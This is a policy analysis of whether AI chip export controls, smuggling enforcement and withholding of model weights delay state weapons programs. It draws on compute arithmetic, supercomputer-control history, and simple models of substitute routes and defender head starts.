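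CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) summarises an estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the total through 2025 was equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

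Indictments and press investigations account for the lower end of Epoch AI's range. The rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling, so the upper end is much less certain. Trade records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

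Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* (Tom's Hardware). The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to settle claims about the scale of smuggling. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the missing ones, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List in November 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

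A weapons program needs very few chips by comparison. The four servers that could run Kimi K3.1 Pro would contain 32 chips. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found that the average advertisement for banned servers claimed a stock of about 1,200 chips. Sellers may well exaggerate, but even a tenth of that would equip several programs.

The United States has restricted exports to China's main nuclear weapons institute, the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, since putting it on the Entity List in 1997. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that the academy had still bought American chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years. Many were ordinary commercial chips available from Chinese resellers.

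### How many chips does a model need?

A simple formula gives the time needed to train a model:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

Suppose training a general model takes 10^25 operations. The developer has 5,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40% of that speed. Together the chips perform 2 × 10^18 operations a second, so training takes 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. With 500 chips it would take 19 months, and with 50 it would take 16 years.

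The formula fits DeepSeek's published figures reasonably well. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training would take about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Running at 35% of full speed, 2,048 chips would need 53 days, and DeepSeek reported a little under two months.

Leading companies have mostly stopped publishing their totals, so the largest figure in this table is an outside estimate. The last column assumes the same chips as in the example, running at 40% of full speed.

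| Model | Training operations | Chips needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (general, 2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | about 145,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (general, 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | about 11,000 |
| Evo 2 (DNA, 2025) | about 2 × 10^24 | about 600 |
| AlphaFold 2 (protein shapes, 2021) | about 3 × 10^21 | 1 |

Training Grok 4 took over 100,000 times as many operations as training AlphaFold 2. Export controls can plausibly prevent a country from getting 145,000 chips, but they have no realistic chance of preventing a government from getting a single chip. Evo 2 is an intermediate case, since its developers used more than 2,000 H100s, far above the November rule's limit of about 760, but a developer willing to wait 100 days could train a similar model while staying below the limit.

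President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI reflected this difference. It required developers to report general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the limit a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. About 30 chips could reach the lower limit in 100 days. A reporting requirement can work for American companies but not for a secret foreign program. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

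Inference takes far less computing than training. Suppose 30 scientists each send a model 100 requests every working day. The model reads and writes a total of 20,000 tokens per request and performs 100 billion operations per token. That adds up to 1.5 × 10^21 operations a year, less than a six-thousandth of the training run in the example. One chip running at 10% of its full speed could do that work in six months. The program would need more chips mainly because a large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory.

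Chip controls start to matter again when a state wants to use AI on a large scale. Running 10,000 copies of the same model around the clock, at 50 tokens a second each, would require about 500 chips running at 10% of full speed. A million copies would need about 50,000. China could divert that many chips to a priority project, though this would considerably harm its AI companies. The other sanctioned states would struggle to obtain that many.

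### What became of the controls on supercomputers

The United States has tried before to slow foreign weapons programs by restricting computers. In the mid-1960s it refused to let France import a Control Data 6600, then among the fastest computers, for its nuclear weapons program. The French government started a program to build its own computer industry, and France tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968.

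India had a similar experience two decades later. It asked for a powerful Cray supercomputer, but the United States agreed to sell only a weaker model for weather forecasting, with safeguards against weapons use. India then set up its own supercomputing centre, which by 1991 had built a machine from many ordinary processors working together. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

After the Cold War, the United States kept its export controls on computers but repeatedly relaxed them because ordinary computers were getting faster. The limit for civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China rose from 7 billion theoretical operations a second in 1996 to 190 billion in 2002. Enforcement sometimes failed. In 1998, IBM's Russian subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling computers to the nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov without a licence, and paid a fine of $8.5 million.

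The controls may still have delayed some work, and nobody knows how these programs would have gone with better computers. But designing a basic nuclear weapon is a fixed task, and computers that anyone could buy soon became fast enough for it. The United States designed the weapons in its current stockpile on computers much slower than a modern phone.

AI chips are in one respect easier to control than supercomputers were. India could build a supercomputer from processors sold on the open market, but a developer that wants to match the American frontier needs huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. The controls also cover the machines that make the chips. Restrictions on frontier training could therefore last longer than the supercomputer controls did. For tasks that existing models can already do, the controls still weaken over time, because each year a cheaper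 computer can run an equally capable model.

### Is compute the wrong thing to control?

Gupta and Reddie argue that American policy rests on the mistaken belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much compute went into training it, so that restricting compute is enough to prevent misuse. They call this belief the LLM (large language model) Mirage. They accept that compute matters for building frontier models, but they object to using it as a measure of how easily someone could turn a system into a weapon.

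Gupta and Reddie describe several weapons-relevant AI systems that did not need a frontier model. Most of their examples involve conventional weapons. Ukraine's military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. A dataset from China trains software to pick out the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. They also cite an experiment in which a drug-discovery AI system proposed thousands of potentially lethal compounds.

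*Small models, big threats* (2026), which uses data on more than 5,000 published language models, reports that the model size needed for a competitive score on common tests fell by up to a factor of ten in a year. The paper is indirect evidence about weapons programs because it looks mainly at social harms that someone could cause with a home computer, but smaller models would also help a weapons program with little hardware.

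Gupta and Reddie also complain that a rule without a clearly defined harm becomes a bargaining chip. When Commerce announced it would drop the Diffusion Rule, it cited burdens on industry and relations with allies, but did not discuss which weapons the rule might have prevented. The debate since then fits this description fairly well. According to Rhodium Group, people who want tighter controls on China now argue mostly about whether AI will soon improve itself and give the leading country a decisive advantage. That may be a good reason for controls, but it has little to do with biological weapons work.

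*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the case for governing AI through compute, but concedes that such measures could be ineffective against small specialised models and suit risks from a few very large general ones. Supporters of compute controls mainly reply that chips are physical objects that come from a few suppliers and that officials can count, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. A measure that restricts only some dangerous systems can still be worth having.

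Some of Gupta and Reddie's evidence is also weaker than it looks. They point out that DeepSeek and Tencent trained strong models on chips that complied with the export rules. But DeepSeek's chip, the H800, complied because Commerce had set its 2022 limits badly, and DeepSeek still needed about 2,000 of them, so the example doesn't show that compute was unimportant. Small language models are also often distilled from large ones, so limits on large training runs can eventually affect small models.

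Gupta and Reddie propose instead testing what AI systems can do and adjusting the controls as the results change. This would probably produce better rules for companies that cooperate, but no American agency can test a model that a foreign weapons program keeps on its own computers. If the tests showed that a dangerous task needed only mid-range chips, Gupta and Reddie would have the Commerce Department restrict those chips. Gamers, universities and film studios buy them by the million, so smuggling would be even harder to stop.

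Gupta and Reddie are therefore right about specialised models, and largely right about a small team using a downloaded model. Their argument is much less persuasive for the general models such a team would download, because someone has to train them first.

### How scarce chips slow open-weight models

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which have much less computing power than their American rivals. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They identified the buildings with enough cooling equipment for AI chips, worked out how much power those buildings could use, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. The site appears to have the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s (range 36,000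 to 141,000), or about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Comparing single sites may exaggerate the gap between the countries, since China could spread its chips over more buildings. But the gap in production is just as large. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly 4% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations had calculated a similar share for 2026, 4% on generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei could make, falling to 2% in 2027.

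Foreign chips make up for some of this. Grunewald, who also co-wrote the CNAS study, thinks smuggled and rented chips probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power. If so, a crackdown on both could slow Chinese developers more than any change in official chip sales. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement and an end to H200 sales would raise the American lead in computing power from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 the lead could be 5 to 17 times, depending on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

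The November rule may already be affecting release schedules. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but has delayed it, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, and the new rule could push it into 2027. These accounts come from unnamed people familiar with the companies, who may have reasons to make the controls look effective or harmful.

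A slower release schedule would give weapons programs older models to work with. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its newest one is three months old on average, compared with six months old if it releases one every year. Each model might also improve less on the last, because the company would have less computing power for both experiments and training. These changes would affect a Russian or Iranian program even though it had bought no chips and broken no American rule.

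Chip scarcity can also lead developers to make models that are easier to run. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that it says matches models with two to three trillion because of a new design. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.4 would fit on a single server with eight H200s, while Kimi K3.1 Pro needs three or four such servers. If Z.ai's claim is correct and it publishes the weights, as it did for GLM-5.2, a small program could get similar help with as little as a quarter of the hardware.

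The controls also do little to limit where people run a Chinese model after its release. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips around the world already run Chinese models. A shortage of chips in China also doesn't slow American companies that publish their own models' weights, as Amazon did with Ergo.

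## How much does closing one route delay a state?

Closing one route delays a state very little if a faster one stays open. Closing the fastest route can delay the state by a year or more, but only in gaining abilities it doesn't already have.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a simple way to estimate the delay. Each route has a rate, which describes how quickly it yields an adequate substitute for the withheld model. A substitute is adequate if it can do the task the state cares about, even if it is weaker in general. A route with a rate of 0.5 a year would take two years on average if it were the only one. When a state can try several independent routes at once, the rates add:

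expected wait in years = 1 ÷ sum of the yearly rates

### A worked example

Suppose a hosted model gains a new ability, and a state cannot openly buy access to it. The state could wait for a foreign open-weight model with the same ability (a rate of 1.0), develop one at home (0.3) or use resold access (0.2). These rates are invented. Buying a resold account takes an afternoon, so the low rate for resold access reflects the difficulty of getting useful, reliable answers without exposing the program.

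| Routes left open | Sum of rates | Expected wait | Chance of a substitute within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.5 | 8 months | 78% |
| All but resold access | 1.3 | 9 months | 73% |
| All but domestic development | 1.2 | 10 months | 70% |
| All but open weights | 0.5 | 24 months | 39% |
| Domestic development only | 0.3 | 40 months | 26% |

Closing resold access delays a state by about one month while open weights are available, but by 16 months once they are not. A measure against resellers can therefore look nearly pointless now but become valuable if companies stop publishing the weights of strong models.

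None of these delays applies to an ability the state already has. If it has a good enough model on its own servers, closing all three routes wouldn't delay the state at all.

The delay to the weapons work is also shorter than the delay in getting the model. Suppose a project would take 36 months without the model, and the model lets the staff work 25% faster from the day they get it. The project takes about 30.4 months if they get it after 8 months, and 33.6 months if they get it after 24. Closing open weights therefore delays access by 16 months but the project by only about three, and closing resold access delays the project by about a week. The project delay would be longer if the model could solve a problem that the staff can't, and zero if the project were waiting for enriched uranium anyway.

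### Adversaries and defenders

Withholding a model also keeps it from people who would use it for protection, such as vaccine researchers and small security teams. Commey shows that restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. In the paper's illustrative baseline, sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so adversaries wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17.

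Commey warns that this alone does not justify publishing the model, because release also reaches people who would never have found a substitute. Commey calculates a group's benefit from release as the model's usefulness to that group, multiplied by the chance that the group would otherwise still have no substitute by a given date. After a year, that chance is 22% for the state in the example and close to 100% for an amateur with no other route. Withholding a model therefore hinders amateurs much more than states, and that may be reason enough to do it.

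How useful the model is to each side can also reverse the comparison between adversaries and defenders. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use out of the model, so its release helps adversaries slightly more than defenders.

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, giving selected defenders the model first in 31.3%, keeping access controlled in 18.3%, and publishing them with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend heavily on the range of assumptions allowed. When Commey widened that range, controlled access did best in 32.3% of cases, about as often as publishing the weights with safeguards.

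### Where the assumptions fail

Adding the rates is correct only if the routes are independent, but these routes share inputs. Chinese developers make some of the best open-weight models partly with distilled answers and smuggled or rented American chips. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggests that Kimi K3 may reflect the power of American technology for these reasons.

Better detection of resellers could also slow open-weight releases, because distillers buy through the same resellers. If closing resold access also cut the open-weight rate in the example from 1.0 to 0.7, the wait would rise to 12 months instead of 9. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 may be an early case. The Business Times reports that safeguards against distillation have helped to delay it. But stopping most distillers may not be enough. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that once one Chinese developer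 has extracted an ability, others can distil it from that developer's model.

Closing one route can also speed up another. If losing resold access made the government spend more on domestic development, and this raised the domestic rate from 0.3 to 0.5, the expected wait would go back to 8 months.

Commey treats access as all or nothing, but an open-weight substitute that translates well and repairs short programs may still fail at a long software project. The delay therefore differs by task, and a single figure doesn't show this. The state also has to be able to run the model. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, so a poorly funded program might not be able to use the model until long after its release.

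The model also assumes constant rates, so it treats an adequate open-weight model as equally likely to appear on any day. Real releases are more regular, but this has a limited effect on the result. If the open-weight model always arrived after exactly 12 months, the expected wait would be about 9.4 months with all three routes open and 10.4 months without resold access.

The biggest problem is that nobody has measured these rates for biological, chemical or nuclear work. Commey's evidence comes mostly from hacking and release dates, and Commey presents the parameter values as illustrative. The measured lags between hosted and open-weight models are only a rough guide to one of the rates, because a laboratory may need months to put a new model to use. The example is good for comparing measures but not for forecasting.

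### Which route matters most to each kind of state?

For the United States and China, the domestic route matters most. Both already have domestic models good enough for much of the work, so a foreign company's refusal would delay a declared weapons laboratory very little. In China, the domestic and open-weight routes are largely the same, because Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their best models. Measures that slow Chinese developers, such as chip controls, are the most likely to delay a Chinese program, but they would delay only its access to new abilities. The two governments may also want some abilities less than other actors do. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, told Lawfare that biological capabilities would be very risky in the hands of rogue actors but less interesting to a superpower.

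Foreign open-weight models are the most important route for Russia, Iran and North Korea. The leading American services exclude all three, and buying access through a reseller would expose their requests to both the reseller and the provider. Russia could fall back on GigaChat 4, but Iran and North Korea have no known domestic model that is nearly as capable. Ending the release of strong open-weight models would therefore delay these states more than restricting hosted access any further. No single government can end these releases, because both Chinese and American companies publish such models. A state that stole a strong model would also escape the delay immediately, at least until that model became outdated.

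A small program in a country under no sanctions depends most on hosted services for its ordinary work, because it can open an account as easily as a university can. It relies mainly on open-weight models for work it has to hide, but it may lack the engineers and chips to run a large one well. Customer screening probably delays this kind of state the most. A Russian laboratory that lost an account could switch to a downloaded model within days if it already had one running, while a few dozen biologists with no AI engineers could plausibly need several months to set up a downloaded model.

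### Are short delays worth having?

Even a few months can matter if defenders use the time. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a laboratory's choice between releasing a new AI with strong hacking skills to everyone, giving it to defenders first, and withholding it from both sides. Attackers need only a working exploit, while defenders have to find the flaw, write and test a patch, and wait for users to install it. In the paper's model, giving both sides better AI therefore led to more attacks without helping defenders much.

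Giving defenders a head start worked better. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, the best head start was about 168 days, which reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox.

The 168-day figure rests on weak inputs. Landolt and colleagues estimated each model's skills by asking five simulated experts, all of them run on GPT-5.1. They also assumed that attackers would stay one generation behind for the whole period, which a state with other routes might not do. Commey allows for those routes. A head start works only if the defenders finish before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release:

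chance of success = d ÷ (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a) × t))

Here *d* is the yearly rate at which defenders finish their work, *a* is the sum of the adversary's rates, and *t* is the length of the head start in years.

The state in the example has a combined rate of 1.5. With a six-month head start, a defence that takes about 63 days on average, the figure Landolt and colleagues use for fixing software flaws, would be ready in time in about 77% of cases. A defence that takes a year on average would be ready in time in only about 29%. Biological defences may often be closer to the second case, since the first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation. There is hardly any defence against a nuclear weapon that a few months with a better model would help to deploy.

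Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues for making the most of "adaptation buffers". The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to a podcast interview with her, *Helen Toner*, describes these as the periods between the first demonstration of an ability and its wide availability. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), such periods exist because the developers who spend most on compute reach an ability first, and others follow as training becomes cheaper. For the same reason, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) expects restrictions on models to become less feasible over time and recommends investing in defences as well.

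Obstacles can also deter some people even if determined people can get past them. The online essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* guesses that removing virology data from open-weight models, or making them unlearn it, could cut the risk from bioterrorists by a factor of two or three, even though they could train the material back in. These measures work much less well against a government that can assign engineers to the retraining. A commenter on the essay suggested that North Korea probably couldn't build a frontier model but might be able to retrain a published one on a large scale. Obstacles are more likely to matter to a small program, or to one whose leaders are unsure the project is worth the trouble.

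### Chips after the weights have spread

Hendrycks also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which compares controls on advanced AI chips to controls on fissile material. It calls on governments to know where the chips are and to stop smugglers from supplying rogue actors. Chip controls could still limit a state after a model's weights have spread, because the state can run only as many copies as its chips allow.

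The argument is strong for large-scale work. A program that wanted to run 10,000 copies around the clock would need both the weights and roughly 500 chips before it could start. If the weights took 8 months to get and the chips took 24, the program would wait 24 months. Delaying the weights by another year would not change that, but each extra month spent getting the chips would delay the program by a month.

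The argument is weak for a few dozen scientists who want help with papers, code and failed experiments. They need so few chips that the weights are usually harder to get than the chips, and many useful weights are already free to download.

Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that governments could enforce nuclear nonproliferation to some degree because bomb-makers need enriched uranium, a scarce physical material. AI chips are physical too, but companies around the world use them for ordinary business, and smugglers already move them in large numbers. Tracking chips could therefore limit how far Iran or North Korea expands its use of AI, but it is unlikely to stop China from supplying a weapons program.
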